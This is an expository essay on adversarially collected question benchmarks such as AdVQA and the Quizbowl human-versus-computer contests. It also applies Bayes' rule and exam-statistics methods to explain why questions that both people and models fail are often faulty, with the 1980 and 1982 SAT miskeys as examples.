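The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The rule is given the type of each question, and it can answer "unanswerable", which was not on the models' list of possible answers. That answer scored 8.83 percent on the third type, which makes up about 41 percent of the test set, so it added between 3 and 4 points to the rule's overall score. Without those points the rule would score about 28, slightly below most of the models.

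On yes/no questions, the rule scored 66 percent and the retrained MoViE+MCAN models scored 50 percent, no better than random guessing. The likely reason is that the live model answered "yes" too often, and the retrained models probably did too. The right answer to about two thirds of the yes/no fooling questions was "no", so the live model must have answered "yes" to those.

On AdVQA, BERT did almost as well as the models with access to the image. VisualBERT scored 27 points higher than BERT on VQA v2, but less than 2 points higher on AdVQA. BERT usually guessed "stop" when a question mentioned a sign or text, "new york" when it asked for a city, and "tennis racket" when it asked what someone was holding.

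In the first version of Sheng and colleagues' paper, the large OSCAR model scored 92.64 on the VQA v2 questions about the validation photographs, probably because it had trained on many of them. It scored 31.60 on AdVQA's questions about photographs from the same set.

Sheng and colleagues further trained VisualBERT and a similar model, ViLBERT, on AdVQA's 10,000 validation questions. The models' test scores rose from about 32 to 39.5 and 38.1 respectively, a larger gain than UNITER-B got from training on Adversarial VQA. Nobody then wrote new questions against the improved models, so it is unclear whether they would have been harder to fool.

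### Counting and reading

About 36 percent of the test questions have numerical answers, compared with 12 percent in VQA v2. In the validation set, 28 percent of questions begin with "how many". Question writers thus often used counting to fool the model, even though it was built partly from a counting system.

Clocks, signs and brand names were common subjects too. M4C receives the words that a separate program finds in the image, and it scored higher than any other model in the main comparison. A second version of M4C, trained only on datasets about reading text in images, scored 32.89 on VQA v2 and 33.84 on AdVQA. On AdVQA, it beat every model that could not read text in images, including several with twice its score on VQA v2.

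But reading may not account for all of M4C's lead. In the first version, M4C was 5 to 6 points ahead of VisualBERT on number questions and other open-ended questions, where reading should help, and only 1 point ahead on yes/no questions. In the published version, it was 8 points ahead on yes/no questions and about 1 point or less on the others. One of these sets of figures may contain a mistake, since VisualBERT's published scores by type average about 35 but its overall score is 32.

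The share of questions that require reading is also uncertain. Sheng and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on the validation images and found the answer among the recognized words for 11.1 percent of the questions. In the hand-checked sample of 50, 16 questions required reading. The program misses questions that require reading but whose answer is not in the text, such as whether two signs match. But the sample looks odd too, because only one of its questions required counting. Since 28 percent of the questions begin with "how many", a random sample of 50 should contain about 14 of them.

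### The live model and its retrained copies

MoViE+MCAN scored 13.89 as the live model. When Sheng and colleagues retrained it with three other seeds, the average score was 30.02. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the model's initial settings and the order of the examples. Copies trained with different seeds usually reach similar overall scores but differ in some of the questions they get wrong.

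The writers saw answers from only one copy of the model, the live one, and kept a question only if that copy got it wrong, so it earns almost no points on the questions they kept. Some of those questions exposed a weakness that every copy shares. Others exposed a mistake that the other copies don't make, and a new copy earns points on these.

The live model's score on AdVQA is 56 points below the retrained copies' score on VQA v2. On AdVQA, the retrained copies score 16 points higher than the live model, which is still 40 points below their own VQA v2 score. By this rough measure, most of the difficulty carried over to copies that nobody had written questions against. The other models in the table did about as badly.

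Sheng and colleagues offer a second explanation for the 16 points. Developers save a model several times during training and later pick the best version. For the retrained copies, Sheng and colleagues picked the version that did best on AdVQA's validation set, which did not exist when they chose the live model. This could also explain why the copies scored nearly 4 points lower than the live model on VQA v2.

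A later study makes it unlikely that this accounts for most of the gap. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP-ViL in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*. CLIP-ViL also combines MoViE and MCAN but processes the image with a newer component. They trained it and selected its settings on VQA v2 alone. It scored 70.72 on VQA v2 questions and 67.12 on a mixture in which one question in ten came from AdVQA, which implies a score of about 35 on the AdVQA questions. CLIP-ViL therefore did far better than the live model even though its settings were not selected on AdVQA, but some of the improvement is due to its newer component.

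### Signs of faulty questions

Two results suggest that some faulty questions got through the checks. One is that "unanswerable" is the most common answer to the open-ended questions that don't ask for a number. Sheng and colleagues added the "unanswerable" box to catch bad questions that had passed the second stage, but they evidently kept some of the questions where people ticked it.

The number of such questions is probably small. Three ticks out of ten give a score of 90 percent, and "unanswerable" averages only 8.83 percent on this type of question, so at most about one in ten of them, or about 4 percent of the whole dataset, can have three or more ticks. The answers to these questions also vary widely, so an answer can be the most common without being frequent.

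These ticks can also raise the human score. If four people tick "unanswerable", each earns full credit for agreeing with the others that the question is bad. A high human score on AdVQA therefore does not necessarily mean that people could answer the questions.

The other sign is the live model's own score, which was 13.89 on the test set and 14.08 on the validation set even though the writer and at least two checkers had judged its answer wrong on every question. On questions where all ten people gave the same answer, it scored only 0.18 and 0.15. The validation score of 0.15 amounts to about four questions out of 2,780 on which ten other people all gave an answer the checkers had called wrong.

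The live model averaged about 19 on the validation questions, and it must have earned nearly all of those points on questions where people disagreed. On at least 14 percent of the validation questions, and possibly as many as 47 percent, at least one person gave the answer that the checkers had rejected. The lower figure assumes that the model got full credit each time, and the higher one assumes that only one person agreed with it each time.

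Sheng and colleagues do not examine why these matches occur, so any link to faulty questions is an inference. Ambiguity is one possible reason. When asked "how many pieces of meat?" about one picture, seven people said 2 and three said 1, perhaps because they differed on what counts as a piece. A model that said 1 would score 90 percent, even if two checkers had marked it wrong. But someone answering in a hurry can also make the same counting mistake as the model, in which case the question is sound.

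Other disagreements are only about wording. Ten people were asked which window in a picture was the largest. Three answered "bottom middle" and three answered "middle", after the program dropped an article. The other four answers were "center", "middle lower", "middle one" and "where a cat sits". All ten people may have meant the same window, but their answers would average only 40 percent if scored against one another.

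In the validation set, at least three of the ten people answering gave the same answer to 97.8 percent of the questions, compared with 93.4 percent in VQA v2. All ten agreed on 27.8 percent, less than the 33 percent that Jolly and colleagues found for VQA v2. AdVQA has fewer yes/no questions, on which complete agreement is easiest. AdVQA seems to contain some faulty questions, but not nearly enough to explain a gap of more than 50 points between people and almost every model.

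### Later models

Models improved on AdVQA over the next few years but still scored far below people. OFA-Large, a leading model on VQA v2 at the time, had an estimated score of about 48, based on the mixtures that Dancette and colleagues used. This estimate could be off by a few points because it depends on a small difference between two averages.

Dancette and colleagues mainly studied whether a model can recognize when it should not answer. They let OFA-Large skip questions when its confidence was low and measured how many it could answer with an error rate of 1 percent. It could answer 16 percent of the questions on VQA v2 alone, but only 1 percent when one question in ten came from AdVQA. OFA-Large was evidently very confident in some of its wrong answers to AdVQA questions. With such a low limit on errors, even a few wrong answer keys would matter, because confident correct answers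 would be counted as mistakes.

A separate program trained to predict OFA-Large's errors worked much better than the model's own confidence. With this program, OFA-Large answered 33 percent of the questions on VQA v2 and 25 percent on the mixture.

The most recent result comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. Before any training on VQA v2, it scored 54.42 on VQA v2 and 30.46 on AdVQA. Ordinary training on VQA v2 raised its VQA v2 score by 32 points and its AdVQA score by 19. The best of several training methods meant to make models more robust brought the AdVQA score to 50.99, only about a point higher than ordinary training did.

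Huang and colleagues also used VQA-CE, a set of VQA v2 questions on which common shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. PaliGemma started at about the same score on this set, 30.68, but the same ordinary training raised it to 71.73. The questions people had written against a live model remained much harder for it. The comparison is uneven, however, because VQA-CE's questions come from VQA v2 and so resemble the training data.

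No score by a model from 2024 or later has turned up for Adversarial VQA, although Li and colleagues asked developers to report results on it alongside VQA v2. No score has turned up for the strongest models of 2026 on either dataset. PaliGemma's score is a poor guide to how those models would do, because PaliGemma is small and Huang and colleagues gave it images of only 224 by 224 pixels. The people who wrote the questions had a magnifier, and much of the small print and many of the distant objects they asked about would be hard for anyone to make out at that size.

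## Contests in which people and models answer the same questions

In AdVQA, the ten people who answered a question also supplied its answer key, so the human score measures how well they agreed with one another. A quiz contest is a stricter test because the writer records the answer first, and then both the models and people who have never seen the question try to give it.

Since 2018, a group around the computer scientist Jordan Boyd-Graber at the University of Maryland has run such contests with questions written against live models. In the first contests, people found the questions about as easy as ordinary ones, but in a 2023 contest, 44 percent of the questions were not answered correctly by any human team.

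### Quizbowl and a screen that shows the model's clues

Quizbowl is a team quiz for schools and universities. A moderator reads a question aloud, and any player may interrupt, or buzz, as soon as they think they know the answer. Each question is a paragraph of clues to one answer, ordered from obscure to obvious, so the player who knows the most should buzz first.

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick Me If You Can*, point out that clues that are obscure to people may be easy for a program. In one of their examples, a question opens with the aria "Un Bel Di" and ends by asking for the Puccini opera about an American lieutenant and Cio-Cio San. Many players need the end of the question to get *Madama Butterfly*, while a simple program gets it from the name of the aria. Similarly, the word "martensite" appears only in questions about steel.

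Wallace and colleagues asked Quizbowl writers to remove this advantage. As a writer typed, the screen showed the live model's top five guesses, updated continually. If the first guess was right, the screen marked the point in the question where the model first guessed it. Another panel highlighted the words that had most influenced the guess.

There were two live models. One was a retrieval system, which searches for stored text that shares words with the question. The other was a neural network that reads the question word by word and picks an answer from a fixed list. For the retrieval system, the highlighted words were the ones that matched. For the neural network, the program estimated how much the model's output for its guess would fall if a word were missing:

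importance of word i ≈ (∂f/∂vᵢ) · vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word, and f is the model's output for the guess. The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to each of those numbers. Multiplying the derivative by the numbers approximates the effect of setting them all to zero, without running the model again for every word.

Wallace and colleagues describe how one writer revised a question whose answer was Johannes Brahms. The first draft said that Karl Ferdinand Pohl had shown this composer some pieces, which became the basis of the composer's *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The model answered correctly by the word "composer". Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, so the writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The writer also named the theme, "Chorale St. Antoni", and mentioned that Ignaz Pleyel may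 have composed it. After these changes, the model guessed Chopin.

The next sentence said that the composer had turned the theme into the *Variations* during a summer in Tutzing. This title led the model to answer Brahms again. When the writer gave the title in German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", the model failed again.

Translating the title into German probably makes the clue only slightly harder for people, since a player who knows the piece would likely still recognize it. Replacing Pohl's name with his job makes the clue harder for anyone who knew the name.

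In two rounds, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural network. Writers could submit questions that the model still answered correctly, so the set includes some of these. In a sample of 100, the most common technique was rewording a familiar clue (38 percent). About a quarter used clues that the models had not seen, and another quarter required several steps of reasoning. For example, one question asked for the man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech, and the model answered Martin Luther King Jr. instead of Abraham Lincoln.

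The writers' recorded edits show how they used the highlighting. One writer saw "ellipse" and "parabola" highlighted and replaced the phrase containing them, after which the retrieval system wrongly answered "sphere". Another fooled the neural network by changing the highlighted word "molecules" to "species". A third repeatedly edited the highlighted words without success and gave up.

Several writers said in interviews that the screen was most useful for exposing clues that earlier questions had overused. One had not realized that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model recognized it. This evidence makes it plausible that highlighting helps, but Wallace and colleagues could not measure how much because they had no group of writers who worked without it.

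### People answered the first questions easily

To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues held an event for people only. They mixed 60 of the new questions with 60 from the national high school championship and read them to current and former college players.

| | Written against a model | Championship questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.7% | 84.2% |
| Share of the question still unread when players buzzed | 41.6% | 28.3% |

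The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. If the two kinds of question were equally easy, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six (p = 0.16). The difference in timing is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0047).

The new questions are also shorter, averaging 107 words compared with 134 for ordinary ones. If the questions in the event were of typical length, players needed to hear roughly 63 words of a new question and 96 of an ordinary one. So there is no sign that writing against a model made the questions harder for people, and it may have made them a little easier.

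This is good evidence about complete questions but weaker evidence about individual clues. The writers were trying to delay the model's correct answer sentence by sentence, but a player can ignore a confusing first sentence and answer from a later one. Some of the early clues that kept the models from answering correctly could therefore be faulty without lowering the human score.

The event also covered only about 5 percent of the questions. Wallace and colleagues expected the rest to be similar because all the questions had gone through the same submission process. That process automatically removed questions that were the wrong length, vulgar or repeated, but these checks would not catch a wrong answer key. The writers' experience was probably a better safeguard, because they knew what players tend to know and by convention ended each question with an easy clue.

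### A lopsided match and uneven transfer

Wallace and colleagues then held live matches between people and models. In the first, a team of national-level players beat a system from the company Studio Ousia by 300 points to 30 over 40 questions. In 2017, the same system had beaten a comparable team by 475 to 200 on ordinary questions.

QANTA's *Competitions*, a history on the Maryland project's website, explains that writers worked against the project's own system and that the questions were then given to the stronger Studio Ousia system. The result is therefore evidence that the questions' difficulty for one model transfers to another, as well as evidence that the questions are fair to people.

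A single match can be misleading. In Carroll (2026), *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, the former *Jeopardy!* champion Roger Craig recalls a 2019 match his team won against a Maryland system by 190 to 160. He thinks they would have won perhaps 60 percent of repeated matches. A score of 300 to 30 is far more decisive, but it still comes from one team and 40 questions.

In a larger event, seven human teams played against several models on more than 400 questions written against the neural network. The players ranged from high school students to *Jeopardy!* champions. Some of the weaker teams had close games, but the human teams won every match.

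Whether a question was hard for other models depended on which live model the writer had worked against. Questions written against the retrieval system were also hard for the neural network and for a third model, also neural, that no writer had worked against. In the first round, that third model's accuracy at the end of the question fell from 54.1 percent on ordinary questions to 32.4 percent on the new ones. Questions written against the neural network were hard for both neural models but had little effect on the retrieval system's accuracy.

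The writers' methods suggest why. To beat a system that matches words, they had to remove names and familiar phrases, which neural models also depend on. An irrelevant clue could also throw off the neural network. It recognized a question about Tiananmen Square from a mention of the *World Economic Herald* until the writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster that runs from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. The added clue did not stop the retrieval system from answering, because such a system mostly ignores words that match nothing.

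This unevenness also helps rule out faulty questions as the main explanation, because wrong answer keys would have lowered the retrieval system's score too.

### Writing against stronger models in 2023

Five years later, writers were working against much stronger models. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which people wrote questions that both people and models then answered.

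The questions were short, without Quizbowl's long run of clues. A writer first chose a Wikipedia page title as the answer. While the writer typed, the screen showed evidence from two search programs and guesses from two language models, DistilBERT and T5. Like the earlier screen, it highlighted influential words. ChatGPT was too slow to include, but writers could consult it separately.

The contest rewarded writers for questions that people answered better than models did. According to QANTA's *2023 Human vs. Computer Open*, the size of that gap determined a quarter of a writer's score. Three other criteria counted for a quarter each: how many questions passed review by editors, whether the questions separated strong players from weak ones, and how varied the subjects were. First prize was $500.

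Even so, Sung and colleagues found that many writers beat the models by writing vague questions. One question asked for a movie starring Chris Pratt and Jack Black with "one of the most popular and well-known icons in video games". The editors objected that "popular" and "well-known" are matters of opinion. Another relied on a 1987 song with a line that rhymes with "ketchup", a description that fits many songs.

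The song clue has the more serious of the two faults, because even an expert would have to guess the answer. Most people who follow movies could name the one with Pratt and Black from those two stars.

*How to stump a computer*, the organizers' guide for writers, gives a test for telling whether a question is hard only for computers or too vague for people as well. Its author had asked students to write questions that computers could not answer, and many of the results were "so vague that no human could really answer" them. One asked for an online series starring a man who had played an SS officer and a woman who had played a spy. The recorded answer was *The Diplomat*, but even someone who had seen every episode of all the series involved could not be sure of it without considering every other actor who had played such a part.

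The guide's improved version describes particular scenes. In one, the SS officer lures a doctor into a car and injects him with poison. In another, the spy kills Nicaraguans whom the CIA is training. The question is still hard, but a person who remembers the scenes knows at once that the answer is *The Diplomat*. The test is whether someone with perfect information could prove the answer correct.

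After hearing this advice, some of the students made their questions specific by combining vague clues. If three clues each fit ten people or things, there may be 1,000 combinations to check. Only one combination might fit, so the question can have a single right answer and pass the test. But a computer is better suited than a person to such a long search, which defeats the purpose of the contest.

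Sung and colleagues found that 57 percent of the questions from trivia experts were acceptable, compared with 38 percent of those from college students. Overall, the writers submitted 399 questions, and the contest used 184 of them (46 percent) after editing.

Sung and colleagues blame the vague questions partly on the strength of the models, since a writer who cannot beat a model with a clear question may try a confusing one. That is plausible, but they did not compare writers who faced strong models with writers who faced weak ones. The earlier contest recruited Quizbowl writers, while this one included students, and the two contests used different kinds of questions. Any of these changes could have lowered the quality of the questions.

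Vague questions are also common where no model is involved. Most of the guide's bad examples come from a German board game. One question is what color a flamingo's feathers are. The answer given is "pink", although the chicks are white. Another is what voltage comes out of a socket, but the answer depends on the country.

### Questions that defeated everyone

Eight human teams and four machines (ChatGPT, T5, DistilBERT and a search-based system called DPR) took part in the answering contest. For each group, Sung and colleagues counted how many of the 184 edited questions all members got wrong and how many only some got wrong.

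| | Defeated every machine | Defeated only some machines |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated every human team | 73 | 8 |
| Defeated only some human teams | 90 | 13 |

For 103 of the questions, or 56 percent, at least one human team gave the recorded answer. These include 90 of the 163 questions that no machine answered correctly. For each of these 90, someone gave the recorded answer without having seen it, which doesn't happen when a question is only claimed to fool models. Apart from the occasional lucky guess, that is strong evidence that the question makes sense and the answer key is right.

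The 73 questions that neither people nor models answered correctly are harder to interpret. Professional editors had already removed or repaired questions they considered vague. Some may still be faulty, but Sung and colleagues caution against assuming so. Writers may have misjudged how easy their questions were, because the people answering had different knowledge and skills.

In one of their examples that supports this, neither people nor machines correctly answered "What color did Real Madrid wear during the 2017 Champions League final?" The question is clear, and a photograph of the match would confirm that the answer is purple. Presumably no one on the teams followed the club closely enough to know.

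Other cases are less clear. One of the questions Sung and colleagues ranked most difficult asked for a substance that can burn people as a gas, causes vomiting in high doses and is the main component of acid rain by weight. The answer is water. They marked the question as too unspecific because many substances fit the first two clues. But only water fits the third, so the question could also count as a fair trick question. Deciding which joint failures come from faulty questions takes judgment, and careful editors might disagree.

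The number of teams also matters. If a fifth of all such teams could answer a question, eight teams chosen at random would still all miss it about one time in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). If only a tenth could answer it, all eight would miss it 43 percent of the time. A contest of this size can therefore confirm that a question is answerable, but it provides only weak evidence that one is not.

The teams were also volunteers, drawn from the trivia community and college students. Sung and colleagues found that only teams familiar with literature and history could answer the questions that best separated strong from weak players. A panel of football fans would have produced a different list of 73. This problem is more serious for trivia than for questions about images, because everyone can usually see the evidence in a picture.

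Self-selection can also make questions look too easy. Under the guide, writers' hardest questions should be a stretch for strong players but within reach of the best. Nearly everyone outside the contest may be unable to answer such a question. This standard is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but much weaker than requiring that ordinary people find a question easy.

The table's machine results also conflict with other figures from Sung and colleagues. In the table, machines answered only 21 of the 184 questions, or 11 percent. Elsewhere, Sung and colleagues report that ChatGPT alone answered 40 percent correctly, and another of their tables implies 34 percent. They do not reconcile these figures. If ChatGPT answered 34 percent correctly, every machine can have missed the same question in at most about 121 cases, instead of 163. The number of joint failures could then be well below 73.

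### Contests that people began to lose

The Maryland group and its partners changed their method for a 2024 contest, which Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) describe in *GRACE*. Six experienced writers and ten editors produced 243 Quizbowl-style questions, each with at least five sentences of clues. The live model, GPT-3.5, gave a guess and a confidence level after every sentence. Writers were to keep its guesses wrong until at least the next-to-last sentence. Each question's writer and two editors reviewed it for ambiguity and factual errors.

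Seventeen human teams then played 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4o, GPT-4 or the smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. The matches were partly meant to confirm that people could answer the questions, and most could by the last clue, but the models were more accurate overall. People were better at judging when they knew the answer, while the models lost points by buzzing too early with wrong answers.

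Even so, models often won. At the contest's MIT site, GPT-4o won all four of its games, according to QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*. The best of the five human teams there won 5.5 of its seven. The writers had tested their questions against GPT-3.5, so GPT-4o's wins suggest that questions that fool one model may not fool a better one. By then, the 2018 questions had also become easy for GPT-4, which answered 80 percent of them correctly when given 60 percent of the clues.

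Live play also gives an incomplete record of what people know, because the moderator stops reading when a team answers correctly. Nobody learns whether the other team knew the answer or would have needed another clue. *GRACE* therefore had fifteen players guess after every clue on 35 to 40 questions, but they found this tedious, and one called it "remarkably hard". The study relied mainly on the contest instead, which gave less complete data from people who were trying harder.

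A 2025 contest solved part of this problem by recording people's answers before any model could influence them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates in every game. On one type of question, the people on a team first agreed on an answer, then saw their AI teammates' answers, and then gave a final answer.

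The people's first answers were right 42.6 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.2 percent. Gor and colleagues also compared the average accuracy of people and AI on each question. They called a question harder for one side if that side's accuracy was more than 20 points lower, and hard for both if each scored below 40 percent.

| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Harder for people | 45% |
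| About equally hard | 26% |
| Hard for both | 18% |
| Harder for AI | 11% |

Gor and colleagues wanted questions on which neither people nor models would succeed alone, so that cooperation would matter. The low human score therefore isn't evidence that writing against a model goes wrong. But few questions gave people a clear advantage, even though the writers deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses. The AI teammates ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best, so the share of questions that are harder for AI than for people has probably shrunk. Carroll reports that computers are catching up even on questions designed to favor people.

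In the 2025 contest, players saw the AI answers and explanations and could then discuss the question again. Gor and colleagues report that when the people and their AI teammates had all been wrong at first, the team reached the right answer 5.5 percent of the time, so those questions were answerable. For the rest, the contest results cannot be used to tell whether the teams lacked the knowledge or the questions were badly written. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors came from incorrect or poorly written questions.

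## Why failure by both people and models points to a faulty question

Some of the 73 questions that everyone failed in the 2023 trivia contest may have been faulty, and others may have been too hard. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides an estimate of how likely a question is to be faulty when everyone has failed it.

### Faulty questions build up among a model's failures

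Suppose writers produce 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5 percent) are faulty. The live model fails all 50, either because they have no single right answer or because the key rejects it. It also fails 10 percent of the 950 sound questions. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative. The model then has 145 failures, 50 on faulty questions and 95 on sound ones. In the notation of Bayes' rule, where the bar means "given that":

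P(faulty | model fails) = P(model fails | faulty) × P(faulty) ÷ P(model fails)

= (1 × 0.05) ÷ (1 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.34

Keeping only the questions the model got wrong raised the share of faulty questions from 5 to 34 percent, because it removed 855 sound questions and no faulty ones.

In real datasets, too, faults are concentrated among the examples that models get wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged the examples where a model's predictions conflicted most strongly with the recorded label, and crowd workers checked them. Wrong labels made up at least 3.3 percent of the test sets on average, but 51 percent of the flagged examples. They probably made up less than 51 percent of all the models' mistakes,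 because the program flagged the most suspicious ones.

People who search for a model's errors also bring back many unclear cases. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes a contest in which ten participants looked for photographs that a program had probably labeled wrongly. They submitted 10,668 image-label pairs, and other people judged whether each label fit. For 38.5 percent of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" got two thirds of the votes. The search for errors may account for only part of that share, because some labels, such as "coach", are hard to judge from almost any photograph, and there is no comparable figure for ordinary pairs.

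As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their failures. If the model fails only 1 percent of the sound questions, it has about 60 failures, and 84 percent of them are on faulty questions. *Stands to Reason* (2025) reports this effect in tests of whether models can recognize idioms. Human annotators reread the examples marked as model errors and judged many of the larger models' answers valid. The larger models made so few real mistakes that mislabeled and ambiguous examples accounted for much of their apparent errors, even though the datasets as a whole were not especially bad.

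### What a panel of people adds

Suppose a panel of people answers the 145 questions that the model failed. The panel misses 5 percent of the sound questions and 90 percent of the faulty ones. It gives the recorded answer to the other 10 percent of faulty questions, either by luck or by making the same mistake as the writer. The model and the panel then both miss 45 faulty questions and about 5 sound ones, so about 90 percent of the questions they both miss are faulty.

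The panel's contribution is easier to see in odds. Before the panel answers, the odds that one of the model's failures is faulty are 50 to 95. Failure by the panel multiplies those odds by the ratio of its two failure rates:

(50 ÷ 95) × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) = (50 ÷ 95) × 18 ≈ 9.5

Odds of 9.5 to 1 are a probability of about 90 percent. The factor of 18 assumes that the panel can answer most sound questions. If it can answer only 30 percent of them, it misses 70 percent, and the factor falls to 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.3. The questions that both the panel and the model fail then include 45 faulty ones and about 67 sound ones, so 40 percent are faulty, compared with 34 percent of all the questions the model fails. When crowd workers fail a graduate chemistry question, their failure is similarly weak evidence that the question is faulty.

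The following table gives the share of faulty questions in each group when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Model fails | Model and panel both fail | Model fails, panel answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 34% | 90% | 5% |
| Model fails only 1% of sound questions | 84% | 99% | 36% |
| Panel answers only 30% of sound questions | 34% | 40% | 15% |
| Only 1% of all questions are faulty | 9% | 65% | 1% |

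The last column matters most to people who collect questions with a live model, because it shows the questions they keep. With the original numbers, the panel brings the share of faulty questions back down to 5 percent. With the stronger model, the panel still lets through 5 faulty questions, but only 9 sound ones remain, so more than a third of the finished test is faulty. A human check that was good enough in 2021 may be much too lenient when the model rarely fails a sound question.

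In Adversarial VQA and AdVQA, people could not fail a question as a group, because their own answers were the answer key. The nearest equivalent to a group failure is strong disagreement among them.

### People and models often fail the same sound questions

Multiplying the odds by 18 assumes that the panel is no more likely to miss a sound question the model missed than one it got right. This is rarely quite true. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, familiar answers were easier than rare ones for both the models and the human solver. The panel and the model will therefore both miss a sound question with an obscure answer more often than the calculation predicts. The question about the color of Real Madrid's shirts in 2017 was probably an example.

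In the worst case for the numbers above, the model also misses every sound question that the panel misses, which is 5 percent of 950, or about 48. The joint failures are then 45 faulty questions and 48 sound ones, so the faulty share falls from 90 percent to 49 percent. That is still about ten times the original 5 percent, but a collector who threw out every joint failure would discard more sound questions than faulty ones.

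Models also tend to miss the same questions, so failure by many models is weaker evidence of a faulty question than it seems. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions to twelve models, and all twelve missed 107 of them. If each model missed 20 percent of sound questions independently, all twelve would miss the same sound question about four times in a billion, and practically all of the 107 would have to be faulty. But when the researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the answer keys, it found no fault in 42 of the 107.

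| Questions reviewed | Number | Key wrong, outdated or open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 |

The steep rise fits the probability argument, though no human panel answered these questions. The reviewer is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the others. On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models had chosen the same rival answer, and on 45 of those the reviewer chose it too. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not have clinicians judge the questions, which they describe as "warranting review".

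### Whose mistakes matter in exams

Exam makers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models, and they look at who missed a question as well as how many. If the answer key is wrong, strong candidates lose the point for finding the right answer, while a weak candidate may gain it by choosing the recorded answer by mistake. One common check is the correlation between success on one question and the score on the whole test. This is normally positive, and a negative value means that people with higher scores tend to do worse on that question.

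NCES, the US agency responsible for the national school assessment, would delete a question if students who do well on the other questions are less likely to answer it correctly. *Reviewing the TIMSS 2019 Achievement Item Statistics*, by Fishbein, Foy and Tyack, describes a similar review for an international test of mathematics and science. A question on that test that is unusually hard, or that barely separates strong from weak students, may have a translation or printing error.

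Stahl and Applegate (2013), in *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, caution that a low success rate combined with a negative correlation can come from ambiguity or several right answers as well as from a wrong key. They tested other warning signs in a simulated exam with deliberately wrong keys. Three statistics combined caught 68 of the 80 cases with wrong keys and raised no false alarms among 14,640 sound ones. More than half of the misses involved the hardest question with a wrong key. Few candidates know the answer to a very hard question, so few lose a point when the key is wrong.

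The same check works on AI benchmarks. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used correlations of this kind to choose questions from nine benchmarks for experts to review. In the best case, 84 percent of the chosen questions had clear flaws. They also cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-last to second place after faulty questions were revised.

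A sound question can also have a negative correlation, however. Truong and colleagues show that the correlation must be positive if a benchmark measures a single skill. When it measures several, a sound question may draw on a skill that the highest scorers lack. The check also can't be used when everyone misses a question, because identical scores on that question leave the correlation undefined.

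### Faulty questions that nearly everyone gets "right"

The calculation assumed that the model fails every faulty question. That assumption does not hold for two famous exam questions, because the test writers and the candidates made the same mistake.

In October 1980, about 830,000 American students took a preliminary college entrance exam with a question about two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base, whose triangular faces were all the same size. The question, reproduced in Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, asked how many faces would be exposed if the pyramids were joined at a triangular face. The official answer was seven, because the pyramids have nine faces in total and joining them hides two. But four of the remaining faces line up in pairs, and each pair forms a single flat face, so only five faces are exposed.

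Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old who had 48 of the 50 questions marked right, built a model to prove his answer, according to Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids*. The testing company accepted it and raised about 250,000 scores. In *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) examined the answers of almost 830,000 students and concluded that even a detailed statistical analysis would not have exposed the error. Presumably most of the strong students had also counted seven.

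The other question appeared on the SAT, the main entrance exam, in May 1982. It asked how many revolutions a small circle makes as it rolls around a circle with three times its radius, before its center returns to the starting point. The official answer was 3, the ratio of the circumferences, as Education Week reported in *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982). That would be right if the small circle rolled along a straight line as long as the large circle's circumference. Going around the large circle adds one more turn, so the correct answer is 4, which was not among the options. Only three of the 300,000 students reported the error, according to Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong*.

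A model can also agree with a wrong answer key. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models matched wrong labels more often than smaller ones because they were better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels. A live model that reproduces the writer's mistake appears to have answered correctly, so the writer discards the question or files it as easy without checking it for joint failure. In multiple-choice tests, a lucky guess that matches the wrong key has the same effect.

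### Telling the kinds of fault apart

Once a question has defeated everyone, the answers people gave are the best clue to the reason.

| Kind of question | Typical answers | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Able people agree on one rival answer | A solution or source that contradicts the key |
| Ambiguous | Two or more groups of answers | Each answer is right under a different reading |
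| Missing information | Scattered guesses, or "can't tell" | Someone names the fact that is missing |
| Sound but hard | Blanks, scattered errors, or one common mistake | A solution or source that confirms the key |

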